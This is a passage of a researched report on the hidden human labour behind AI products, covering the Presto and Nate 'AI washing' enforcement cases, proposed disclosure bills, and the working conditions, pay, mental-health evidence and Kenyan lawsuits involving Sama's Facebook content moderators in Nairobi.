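Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to a cease-and-desist order covering the rules on misleading statements in securities sales, accurate reports to the SEC and internal controls over those reports. The settlement included no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, confirms. The SEC took into account Presto's poor finances, its cooperation and its changes to its disclosures. Presto had raised about $65 million in the two share offerings that the SEC examined. Nasdaq had delisted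 the company by the time of the settlement, and a week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that investors led by Remus Capital were buying its assets for a new private company. Private companies generally don't have to file the kind of public report in which Presto finally disclosed its agents.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate, a shopping app, promised to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. It would choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, faces criminal and civil charges of lying to investors about how the app did this. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims below about his conduct are allegations.

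In February 2020 a prospective investor asked how often a person had to get involved. According to the SEC's (2025) civil complaint, Saniger answered that automation succeeded in 93 to 97 per cent of cases, and in more than 99 per cent on the sites Nate's customers used most. The SEC alleges that contract workers and others were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

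The criminal indictment gives almost the same rate, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarises as "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Hundreds of contractors, known as purchasing assistants, placed the orders from a call centre in the Philippines. CBS News, citing the indictment, reported that orders piled up when a deadly tropical storm hit the country in October 2021, and Nate opened a second centre in Romania. That autumn Saniger also had engineers build bots, simple programs that can complete purchases only on websites they have been trained on. He had previously assured investors that Nate did not use them.

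Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, and prosecutors don't allege that the whole project was a sham. According to the indictment, automation "was always the goal, it was never the reality", as quoted in The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025).

Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees that the rate was a trade secret. Waymo gave Senator Markey the same reason for withholding how often its agents help, and it can be an honest one. But Saniger is also accused of giving investors a false number. According to the SEC, he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them the email addresses of potential investors so that workers could promptly complete those people's orders by hand.

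Nate raised over $42 million, according to the SEC. In June 2022, The Information questioned its use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money, and it closed in January 2023. Investors lost nearly all their money, though Saniger had sold $3 million worth of his own shares.

Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty that December, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The First Real Test* (June 2026) that pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. On that schedule, a trial is unlikely to begin before 2027. The firm calls it the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement.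 The SEC's civil case has moved more slowly because the agency first had to serve papers on Saniger in Spain. The SEC wants him to repay his gains and pay a penalty, and it wants a court to bar him from running public companies.

Saniger faces criminal charges and Presto did not, although Presto's executives also knew that people were doing the work. White & Case, another law firm, argues in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* that the difference reflects the Justice Department's growing confidence in bringing criminal cases about AI. The facts also differ. The SEC charged Presto under a rule that requires only negligence, and Presto had begun to correct its filings. Saniger is accused of staging demonstrations and personally profiting from the deception.

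### What a diner or shopper could claim

Both cases rest on laws that protect people who buy securities. For the SEC, a false statement matters if a reasonable investor would have cared about the truth. Presto could therefore have filled every order correctly and still broken the same rules. One of its executives thought that people made the service better, writing in January 2022 that with humans in the loop, accuracy was "not a major concern".

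For small mistakes in orders and bills, there isn't much of an accountability gap. A diner who got the wrong meal could complain to the restaurant, which had sold the food and could replace it. The diner didn't need to know that somebody in Manila had typed the order. A shopper with a wrong bill could also complain to the shop, but only after noticing the error on a receipt that arrived later.

A serious mistake would be harder to trace. Suppose a diner with an allergy asks for no peanuts and the request never reaches the kitchen. The restaurant is still the obvious party to sue, but to find out where the request was lost, the diner's lawyer would need both the software's transcript and the agent's entry. A lawyer who believed the system was fully automatic would have no reason to ask for the entry.

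Nate's customers were in a weaker position because the app stood between them and the retailer. If a purchasing assistant chose the wrong size, the retailer would have sent what the order specified, leaving the customer to complain to Nate, which no longer exists. The indictment also alleges that Nate put investors' orders first during the backlog after the storm, so ordinary users presumably waited longer. Users had given Nate their addresses and payment details, believing that software would handle them. The charges don't seek anything for them. Users who claimed that Nate deceived them would struggle to show a loss, since someone who received the right shoes at the right price was hardly harmed by having a person place the order.

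In both cases, the workers matter mainly as evidence that the claims of automation were false. The SEC found that Presto hired, trained and supervised its agents, but its order doesn't cover their pay, their targets or how often they made mistakes. That omission is unsurprising, because securities law gives the SEC no authority over a call centre's working conditions. The Nate indictment mentions the storm in the Philippines as the cause of a backlog. Neither case helps to judge how well the workers did the job.

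### Bills on telling the customer

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill, would require anyone handling a customer service communication for a business to state their physical location at the start. A business using AI for customer service would have to disclose that as well. In either case, the customer could ask for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States. Businesses would certify each year whether they had complied, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the rules.

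Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 July 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day, and Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

The bill is aimed at call centres and fits these three products unevenly. It defines a customer service communication broadly, as any telecommunication or wire communication between a consumer and a business "in furtherance of commerce". That could well include a drive-through order whose text is sent to the Philippines. But Presto's agents never spoke to the driver, and the duty to announce an agent's location is unlikely to have been written for agents like them. Presto could more easily have met the other duty, to tell customers they were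 talking to an AI system. For the original version of its product, that would have been true of the voice but misleading about who took the order. Amazon's reviewers are further still from the bill's terms, since they look at footage and don't communicate with the shopper.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet providers, has a narrower plan. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on whether those providers should have to disclose a call centre's location during the interaction, let customers transfer to one in the United States and handle some sensitive calls there. The law firm Steptoe notes in *Press 1 for America* that the FCC is also considering extending some of the rules to other businesses covered by the federal law on telemarketing calls. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (FCC, 2026) appeared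 in the Federal Register in April as a proposed rule, which is not binding unless the agency adopts a final version.

### Human help as ordinary engineering

Amazon responds that human reviewers are common in any AI system that "places a high value on accuracy". This is a good argument, because a company can let people handle whatever its software can't, train the software on their answers and need fewer people each year. This serves customers better than software that gets their orders wrong. Presto's history partly supports the argument, since its second version needed agents for fewer orders than its first. A later version, "Pure AI", worked without any off-site agents, according to Verdict Foodservice, a trade publication.

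Saniger allegedly gave much the same answer as Amazon. After The Information's article in 2022, according to Quinn Emanuel, he maintained that Nate used people only for payment risks, data labelling, training and a few unusual purchases. If the charges are true, this defence was false, though it may be fair for Amazon. Investors and customers could not have used the companies' descriptions to tell the two cases apart.

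A consistent count over time would show whether these systems are relying less on people. The useful figure is the share of transactions that any person, on the premises or abroad, entered, confirmed or changed before the customer got the result. Pure AI passes difficult orders to a restaurant employee, so the number of orders handled abroad would fall to zero even if the restaurant's own staff were still taking many of them. Amazon's target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales suggests that it expected its review rate to fall a long way, but a single figure from mid-2022 can't show whether it did.

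The count of human reviews would have to be published with error rates because, as with robotaxis, the count also falls when software guesses instead of referring a case to a person. An auditor could check a random sample of receipts against the video, or a random sample of orders against the sound recording, including those no person had touched. If reviews fell and errors did not rise, the software had improved.

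Contractors' invoices would be another check. A company can redefine "intervention", as Presto did, but the hours it pays an outsourcing firm for are harder to disguise, and hours per thousand orders should fall if the software is doing more of the work. The figures for all three products date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that a drive-through system sold today may well need nobody abroad.

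## Working conditions of the moderators in Nairobi

A content moderator's mistakes can do serious harm, especially when the posts come from a country at war. From 2019, Facebook's moderation for sub-Saharan Africa was based in an office block on the outskirts of Nairobi, where Sama employed nearly 200 young people from across the continent. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), a Time magazine investigation, is the fullest account of the office. It draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts.

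The moderators spoke at least 11 African languages between them, and Facebook's software had flagged some of the posts they reviewed. Meta told Time that it has more than 20 moderation sites around the world, partly because it often takes a local to understand a word or a political situation. That is a good reason to moderate African posts in Africa, since an Amharic speaker in Nairobi will catch things in an Ethiopian video that moderators in California would miss.

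The public knew little about the arrangement. Facebook disclosed that it used more than 15,000 moderators, most of them employed by contractors, but Sama didn't mention Facebook on its website.

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, and Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg, took over the contract. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that former Sama moderators say a blacklist kept them from applying for their old jobs. Sama kept its annotation business, so the workers it made redundant in 2026 were probably mostly annotators, although some newspapers called them moderators.

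### A shift

Idris, a moderator to whom Perrigo gives a pseudonym, began each day by logging in to software designed by Facebook. A clock started when the first post appeared. Idris had to decide whether to take it down and, if so, give the right reason. Sama's target was an average of 50 seconds per post, which it reviewed every week. Employees said the target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending on workload and staffing. According to Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, court records describe an initial limit of 70 seconds that Sama later cut to 50.

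Moderators were expected to spend about eight hours a day logged in. At 50 seconds per post, that comes to 576 posts a shift. At 70 seconds it would be 411, and at 36 it would be 800.

The target is an average of 50 seconds per item, so a moderator who spends 10 seconds on obvious spam can spend 90 on something harder. The average is more difficult to meet when most of the queue is hard, as it may be during a war. Better software could also make the same target harder to meet every year, by removing the easy cases before moderators see them.

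In 2018 a Facebook vice president, Ellen Silver, wrote that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts". This may have been literally true, but a fixed time per post over a fixed number of hours amounts to a quota. Meta told Time that it asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Idris agreed that the pressure came from Sama's managers, but said they justified it by telling him the client had seen that his handling time was high. Sama did not answer Time's questions about its targets.

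In its guidelines, Facebook told moderators to watch only the first 15 seconds of a long video before approving it, provided that the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's software had flagged a particular moment. Meta said the rule stopped people wasting time on long videos that did not appear to break its policies.

Perrigo suggests that the 15-second rule may explain why some incitement stayed online in Ethiopia. In one two-hour video, a man speaking Amharic called anyone married to a member of either of two other ethnic groups a traitor and an enemy of the state. The Ethiopian group Network Against Hate Speech said in March 2021 that it had reported this video and more than 70 others, and Facebook took at least three more months to remove it. The rule could easily have let the video through at first, but it is a weaker explanation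 for the delay after the report, especially if the group had pointed to the offending passage.

### Scores

A moderator's weekly review covered speed and quality. Sama expected a "quality score" of at least 84 per cent. A more senior quality analyst, usually a former moderator, reviewed some of the same posts, and the analyst's decision was final. The moderator's score fell if the two disagreed about a post, or if both chose to remove it but gave different reasons.

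The score therefore measures how often a moderator agrees with the analyst, a colleague who knows the rules well. A moderator who disagrees loses the point even when the analyst is wrong. Across 576 posts, a moderator who exactly met the target would differ from the analyst on about 92, though in some of those cases only the stated reason would differ.

Moderators who were too slow first got a reprimand from their team leader. If they didn't improve, Sama took them off the Facebook contract and put them on an internal training programme. Idris believed the next step was dismissal.

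More recent accounts from other workers in Nairobi suggest that software now does more of the scoring and that more depends on the result. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) draws on a confidential survey of workers, sent out on Telegram and WhatsApp. One worker said that even a small drop in productivity, or a disagreement with an automated quality assessment, could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Workers also described being "benched", or left waiting without pay for work that may never come. Aman, a moderator from Tigray, the Ethiopian region at the centre of the war, said the system kept flagging ambiguous posts about the conflict and that his scores and bonuses suffered. AlgorithmWatch doesn't say how many people answered, so its article shows how the scoring can work but not how common these experiences are.

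Managers can also abuse a score. A data worker told BehanBox (*Data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery*, 2026) that after they complained about a team leader's threats, reviewers started finding mistakes and their rating fell from 100 per cent to 56. The worker ended up at stage four of a performance improvement plan. This is one person's account of a dispute, and a real decline in the work would have left much the same record. An outside auditor could distinguish retaliation from a real decline by rescoring the tasks without knowing who had done them.

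### Pay

Moderators from abroad earned about 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, including a relocation bonus, according to payslips Perrigo saw. They took home roughly $2.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. Kenyans didn't get the bonus and took home about $1.46 an hour. Sama said it capped moderators' hours at 37 a week, which would raise those rates to about $2.70 and $1.80, but a 2019 contract allowed up to 45 hours without extra pay.

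Two weeks after the article appeared, Sama announced a raise of 20,000 shillings a month for every moderator. Perrigo's *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (2022) puts the new minimum at about 50,000 shillings ($439) a month after tax, or $2.20 an hour. The court records that Odongo examined also put pay in Kenya at $2.20 an hour, against $18 to $20 for moderators in other countries. The records also include a lower figure of about 21,000 shillings a month. That would be under $1 an hour for a full-time worker, so the two figures can't describe the same job at the same time, and the payslips are better evidence.

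Sama argues that pay has to be judged locally. It told Time that its moderators earned three times the Kenyan minimum wage, and that a pay audit after the 2019 complaints had found they already earned double the living wage for the region. Three MIT researchers found in 2021 that average pay at Sama, with benefits, was about 2.5 times the minimum wage. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had argued in 2018 that paying substantially more would distort the local labour market.

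The comparison with the minimum wage is probably sound, but the claim about the living wage depends on how Sama calculates a living wage. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores employers against its own labour standards, examined that calculation for Sama's current staff, who are annotators. Sama left workers' dependants out of the cost of food, usually a poor household's largest expense. Its minimum salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage. This salary was also well below what the worst-paid Facebook moderators took home after the 2022 rise.

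### Recruits from abroad

Facebook needed speakers of languages that few Kenyans know, so Sama advertised across Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate looking for a first job, answered an advertisement for Zulu speakers in 2019. He thought the job meant removing false information. He says Sama told him what he would be watching only after he had moved to Kenya and was asked to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Two moderators from different countries had applied to be "call center agents". Sama says it has since become more open about the job when hiring.

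Moderators who had moved to Kenya for the job found it hard to quit. When Sama dismissed Motaung that August, he lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave the country. Moderators now suing Meta and Sama say they entered Kenya on a special pass instead of a work permit and had to share dormitories with strangers, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Going home was dangerous for some. A moderator from Ethiopia, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, had been imprisoned and tortured there.

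Work permits have also been an issue at Teleperformance. After the death of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian who worked for the company in Kenya, Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) cited media reports that managers had refused her a trip home that her contract entitled her to, and that they knew she could not leave because she had no work permit.

Because of the secrecy agreements, Motaung couldn't explain to his family what had happened to him, and Odongo reports that many moderators felt unable to tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms. Sama also told staff not to comment to journalists and to tell a manager immediately if a journalist approached them.

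### Training and counselling

Sama's preparation of moderators for their first live decision is much less documented than Waymo's training of its remote assistants. Sama said that it developed new training modules after 2019, but did not say how long the training lasted. According to Fairwork, Sama's annotators, who do a different job, now start on training contracts of at most ten days. Every few months, Facebook employees flew in from Dublin to explain new policies and answer questions. Five moderators said that Sama's managers told them before these visits not to discuss their pay.

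Sama employed counsellors in the office, and moderators were supposed to get at least an hour of "wellness breaks" a week. Some said they had to beg for them. A former counsellor said managers had the final say on breaks and repeatedly refused requests because of productivity. Most of the moderators Perrigo interviewed distrusted the counsellors. In January 2022, Wabe was reviewing a video from the Ethiopian war when he recognised friends among the people being killed. He asked for a five-minute break, but his supervisor refused. He walked out and cried for 20 minutes.

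Facebook's software could blur a video or turn it black and white to make it less distressing. One employee never used either option, because a blurred picture is easier to misjudge and a mistake would lower the employee's score.

Sama said it had improved its mental health support after the 2019 complaints and given team leaders extra coaching. It offers departing staff one more month of counselling. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Meta says it requires all its contractors to provide "24/7 on-site support with trained practitioners". A contractor could meet that requirement even if its managers refused staff the time to use the service.

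### The psychiatric evidence

Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined about 140 of the 185 claimants in one of the moderators' lawsuits. He diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports on 4 December 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024).

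Odongo reports that 81 per cent of those evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. The examinations took place about a year after the moderators stopped the work, and Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause.

The people examined were suing for money, which gave them a reason to report bad symptoms. Moderators who felt fine also had less reason to join the case, but the office was small, and the number of claimants is close to the number of moderators who worked there in early 2022, so the claimants can't be a small, unusual minority. If Kanyanya's diagnoses are right, about 113 people had severe PTSD, which is 61 per cent of the 185 claimants even if everyone he didn't examine was well. The rate among everyone who worked in the office since 2019 could be much lower, because many people left before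 the end, although some of them left because they were ill.

The cause is harder to establish. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started, and there was no comparison group, such as Sama's annotators or migrants of the same age in other jobs. Some had lived through war or, like Wabe, torture. All had lost their jobs, which can also cause depression and anxiety. Still, the work probably caused any flashbacks of the killings and child abuse that moderators watched every day. It is much less clear how much of the depression and drinking it caused.

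The press accounts don't name the diagnostic test. "Extremely severe" suggests a graded scale, and a high score on a questionnaire is weaker evidence than a full clinical interview. But Kanyanya met the moderators, many of whom cried during the sessions, so he wasn't relying on a questionnaire alone.

### Surveys beyond the lawsuit

Several surveys and interview studies have included workers who aren't part of the case. Equidem, a labour rights organisation, interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). The workers described PTSD, drug dependence and punishment for speaking out. OpenAI, one of the companies involved, replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Interviews like these show that similar problems exist in several countries and at several firms, but they can't establish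 what share of workers is affected.

In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers, half of whom had moderated content, for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). They found that 89 had seen graphic material at work, 60 of them every day. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Workers who saw graphic material more often did not earn more, even when the researchers controlled for hours and experience.

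The researchers recruited through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. That would inflate the exposure figures more than it would affect the pay comparison within the group. The pay finding is therefore more reliable, and it goes against the idea that moderators are paid extra for the strain.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on an even smaller survey, with 57 responses, conducted with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned what WageIndicator calculates a self-employed data worker needs to live on. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The survey took place during the 2026 redundancies, which probably made the answers more negative.

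Sama invited Fairwork to assess it as an employer after giving up moderation in 2023. It scored 0 out of 10 at first, then 5 after supplying more evidence and promising 24 changes. In a follow-up completed in October 2025, it scored 3, because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had made seven of the promised changes and no longer gave credit for promises alone.

The second assessment drew on 32 workers, whom Fairwork found through unions, academic contacts and social media because Sama would not allow site visits or a company-wide survey. Fairwork says the sample isn't representative and that a missing point means a lack of proof, not necessarily a violation. Sama improved conditions by ending its use of screen-monitoring software, tying the length of contracts to projects, and agreeing to pay for compulsory meetings and time spent correcting tasks. Workers still said they were afraid to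 raise problems because their contracts might not be renewed.

Sama also introduced software that sets daily targets from the team's average performance. Fairwork accepted this as a way to keep targets within normal working hours. The software could have the opposite effect if people skip breaks to keep up, because that would raise the average and therefore the next target.

### Which problems come from being offshore

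American data workers are a useful comparison because they also work for contractors but live in the technology companies' home country. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 of them and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Only 30 per cent were paid when no tasks were available, and 23 per cent had employer health insurance.

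They also described the same pressures on quality as the workers in Nairobi. Some 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Unions have an interest in such results, and these workers train and rate AI systems instead of moderating Facebook. Even so, the time targets, inadequate training and job insecurity seem to come from subcontracting, so moving the Nairobi work to Ohio would probably not have removed them.

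The wage gap in dollars comes from being offshore, but it is much smaller relative to local minimum wages. The American moderators' $15 an hour is about twice the federal minimum, while Sama claimed to pay three times Kenya's. The trauma comes from the content, and American moderators have suffered it too. In 2020, after a lawsuit, Facebook paid $52 million to fund mental health treatment for some of them. Facebook moderators at the outsourcing firm Accenture in the United States and Europe also had to sign a form acknowledging that they might develop PTSD. Such a form mainly protects the employer, but it also warns the worker, and Sama's moderators said nobody had given them one. The moderators in Kenya are still in court, where Meta initially argued that it could not be sued in Kenya.

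Foreign moderators in Nairobi faced a separate problem because their work permits depended on the job. Their Kenyan colleagues in the same office did not have this problem, but a migrant in Dublin or Austin whose visa depended on the job might.

### Organising

In July 2019 Motaung and more than 100 colleagues formed a group called the Alliance and asked Sama to double their pay. They threatened to strike if it didn't respond within seven days. Motaung reasoned that Sama could replace any one of them but not all of them within a month, and that Facebook would notice. Sama flew in two executives from San Francisco, who met employees one by one. Some employees said the executives told them to take their names off the petition or lose their jobs. Sama then dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues and for putting its relationship with Facebook "at great risk". He denies bullying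 anyone. Sama says that there was never a strike or labour action and that the three employees it dismissed had broken workplace rules.

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced an Africa-wide union. Mathenge recounts its founding in *Data Workers Organizing*, a 2024 documentary by one of the union's founders and a former Sama team leader. The Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members by June 2026. Sama's written policy now allows staff to join a union, but Fairwork found that the company had not recognised any independent body of workers.

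### Whether the conditions caused mistakes

These conditions probably made moderators' decisions worse. Nobody can follow an argument in a two-hour video from its first 15 seconds, and a tired person who has seen 500 posts is more likely to miss the meaning of the next one.

Fear also discourages moderators from using their own judgment and reporting bad guidelines. A moderator who is unsure about a post does best to guess what the quality analyst would say, because a wrong guess loses a point and a careful decision takes time. Moderators also have little safe way to report bad guidelines. Jason White, a quality analyst at Sama, emailed a Facebook employee about his pay in 2020 and then faced a disciplinary charge for unauthorised contact with the client. Facebook said that its employee had followed protocol. The charge would probably have discouraged White's colleagues from raising doubts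 about moderation rules too.

There is a case for the time target, since experienced moderators may judge most posts correctly in a few seconds, and dangerous posts would wait longer in the queue without it. The scoring system also catches some errors and gives moderators a reason to be careful.

No published study appears to have measured how working conditions in Nairobi affect moderators' accuracy. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, was offering a judgment when she told Time that the conditions seemed to have seriously affected Facebook's ability to police content in Ethiopia. The American survey recorded whether workers thought they had enough time, but not whether they made mistakes in their work. Research on the accuracy of outsourced moderation in general, covered later, doesn't measure this effect either.

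Sama and Meta could have measured how the time target affected the quality of moderators' decisions. The target varied between 36 and 70 seconds, and Sama recorded each moderator's speed and quality score every week. Comparing the same person's scores under short and long targets would have given a fair first estimate. However, the target was shortest when the office was busiest, and the posts may have been harder in those weeks, which could have skewed the comparison. Sama could have avoided this problem by giving randomly chosen teams an extra 20 seconds for a month and having analysts score their decisions without knowing which team had made them.

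## Three lawsuits in Kenya and the question of where Meta can be sued

Daniel Motaung, whom Sama dismissed in 2019, brought the first of three lawsuits that have tested whether Kenyan courts can hear claims against Meta. Moderators from his office brought another when they lost their jobs in 2023. Two Ethiopians who never moderated for Facebook brought the remaining case with a Kenyan legal organisation. They say that Facebook spread incitement during the war in Ethiopia and failed to remove it.

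Anyone who sues a foreign company over outsourced work has to find the company, deliver the court papers, show that it is responsible for what went wrong, get through appeals and collect the money. In all three cases, Kenyan judges have refused to drop Meta before trial. They have not decided whether Meta is liable, and no claimant has collected any money.

| | Motaung | Dismissed moderators | Ethiopian case |
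|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | May 2022 | March 2023 | December 2022 |
| Court | Employment and Labour Relations Court | Employment and Labour Relations Court | High Court |
| Claimants | Daniel Motaung, for himself and other moderators | 183 named moderators | Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute |
| Defendants | Sama, Meta and its Irish subsidiary | Sama, Majorel, Meta and its Irish subsidiary | Meta |
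| Main complaint | Working conditions and union-busting | Unfair dismissal and a hiring blacklist | Incitement that Facebook promoted and left online |

### Claimants and sums

Sources differ on how many moderators sued. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports 185 claimants, who want $1.6 billion. The ruling of 20 April 2023, Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), lists 183, although one name appears twice. The higher number may come from the appeal, where Sama and Majorel were the first two respondents and the moderators were respondents 3 to 185. Sama's redundancy plan covered 260 moderators, so about 70 per cent of them sued.

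The $1.6 billion can't be right for this case. According to the same ruling, each moderator wants 50 million shillings for unfair labour practices, breaches of constitutional rights and damage to mental health, and another million if Majorel rejected them for having worked at Sama. For 183 people that comes to 9.3 billion shillings, or about $64 million at the exchange rate the Associated Press used. The moderators also want a year's salary, back pay and lifelong treatment, but those claims would have to be worth over $8 million a person to make up the difference.

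Reports differ on the size of the restitution fund sought for victims of hateful posts in the Ethiopian case. Nothias's overview of the three lawsuits, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, puts it at 1.6 billion. The Standard's *Facebook sued for Sh250b in Kenyan Court over role in Ethiopian War* gives a total of 250 billion shillings, about $2 billion when the claimants filed, and allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts the fund at $2.4 billion.

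### Finding Meta and serving the papers

Service is the formal delivery of court papers to a defendant. Serving Sama was simple because it had an office in Nairobi. Motaung says he looked for an official Meta office in Kenya, found none, and then sent the papers by courier and e-mail, according to Mwanaspoti's *Meta faults Kenya court's nod to case filed by South African*.

Meta asked the court to strike it out of the case. It argued that neither the parent company in California nor its subsidiary in Dublin traded in Kenya or came under the Kenyan constitution. It also objected that Motaung had not asked for the court's permission before serving a defendant abroad, which Kenya's civil procedure rules require.

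On 6 February 2023, in *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others* (Kenya Law, 2023), Justice Jacob Gakeri refused Meta's request to end Motaung's case against it. He agreed with Meta that Motaung needed permission, and was not satisfied that the court yet had jurisdiction over the company, but he gave Motaung a chance to put this right. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reported the ruling as a decision that Meta could be sued, which was more than Motaung had won.

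Gakeri granted permission in January 2024, 20 months after Motaung filed. Mwananchi's *Meta loses bid to get out of rights violations case* quotes Gakeri as reasoning that Motaung wanted a chance to prove that the Meta companies were "significant actors" in what had happened to him. Meta then had 21 days to respond.

The other claimants lost much less time. The dismissed moderators got permission on 20 March 2023, the day they filed, and served Meta in California and Ireland. In the Ethiopian case, the High Court allowed service in California in April 2023, after the claimants there also failed to find a Kenyan address. A lawyer who knows the rule can therefore comply with it quickly, though a foreign company can still challenge the court's jurisdiction after being served.

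Meta did so, and the dispute moved to whether it does business in Kenya. The Court of Appeal's judgment of 20 September 2024, Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), records the arguments. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them, paid Kenya's digital service tax and had key staff in the country. She cited an Australian decision that Valve, an American games company, carried on business in Australia because many Australians bought from it online.

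Meta's lawyer, Ms Onyango, answered that a foreign company can trade in Kenya only after complying with the Companies Act. This argument is weak if it means a company can avoid Kenyan courts by not registering. But Meta's underlying concern is reasonable, because if having users in a country were always enough to be sued there, a website could face lawsuits under the laws of nearly every country. The moderators' cases don't depend on so broad a rule, because they concern an office in Nairobi where people worked full time on Facebook's posts.

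The three appeal judges held that whether Meta does business in Kenya was a question of fact, and that Meta had not even filed a sworn statement to support its version. They dismissed Meta's appeals and left the question for trial.

### Whether Meta was the employer

Meta also argued that only Sama had employed the moderators. Their written contracts were with Sama, and Sama accepted that it was the employer. "We are not employers of the applicants," Meta's lawyer Fred Ojiambo told the court, as quoted by Muthoni (2024) in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*.

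On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its agent. Press reports often shorten this to "true employer". His reasons are in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Under Kenya's Employment Act, an employer's agent or manager also counts as an employer, so a worker can have more than one employer. Ongaya used a test from an English case, under which employment requires a duty to provide paid work, a duty to do it, and control by the employer.

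Ongaya found that Meta exercised control through its software, SRT. It gave moderators posts to review, supplied the rules, measured their speed and accuracy, and recorded how long they spent on bathroom breaks. Sama's managers transferred the results to the payslips. Meta owned the work and, in his view, supplied the money, while Sama recruited people, trained them and provided a building.

Neither Meta nor Sama gave Ongaya the contract between them. Sama said it worked for one of Meta's contractors, which it did not name, rather than directly for Meta. Ongaya therefore relied on how the companies behaved. The secrecy that usually protects a client company counted against Meta, because he held that Meta could not escape an employer's duties without showing who had taken them on.

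The missing contract could still change the result. A client that sets standards and checks quality is not necessarily an employer, since any company buying a service does some of both. In a 2022 case against Bolloré Africa Logistics, the same court had the outsourcing agreement before it and found that the contractor was the sole employer.

The moderators may not need to prove that Meta employed them. In the April 2023 ruling, Justice Nduma Nderi held that someone with control and authority over another person can violate that person's rights without being a party to their contract. He also thought it didn't matter whether the violations happened in a physical or virtual office. Mutemi cited an earlier Court of Appeal decision that a business which assigns and supervises outsourced work can't avoid liability when the worker is harmed. If the trial judge accepts this approach, it will matter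 much less which company signed the moderators' contracts.

Kenyan courts have extended outsourced workers' rights in other disputes. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports a decision that these workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. COTU, Kenya's trade union federation, is an interested party in the moderators' case.

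### Orders won and lost

Ongaya also issued orders protecting the moderators until trial. Meta and Sama could not end the moderators' contracts, and contracts about to expire continued automatically. Meta could not bring in moderators through Majorel unless it also kept the existing ones. The companies had to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling", and sort out the immigration status of foreign staff.

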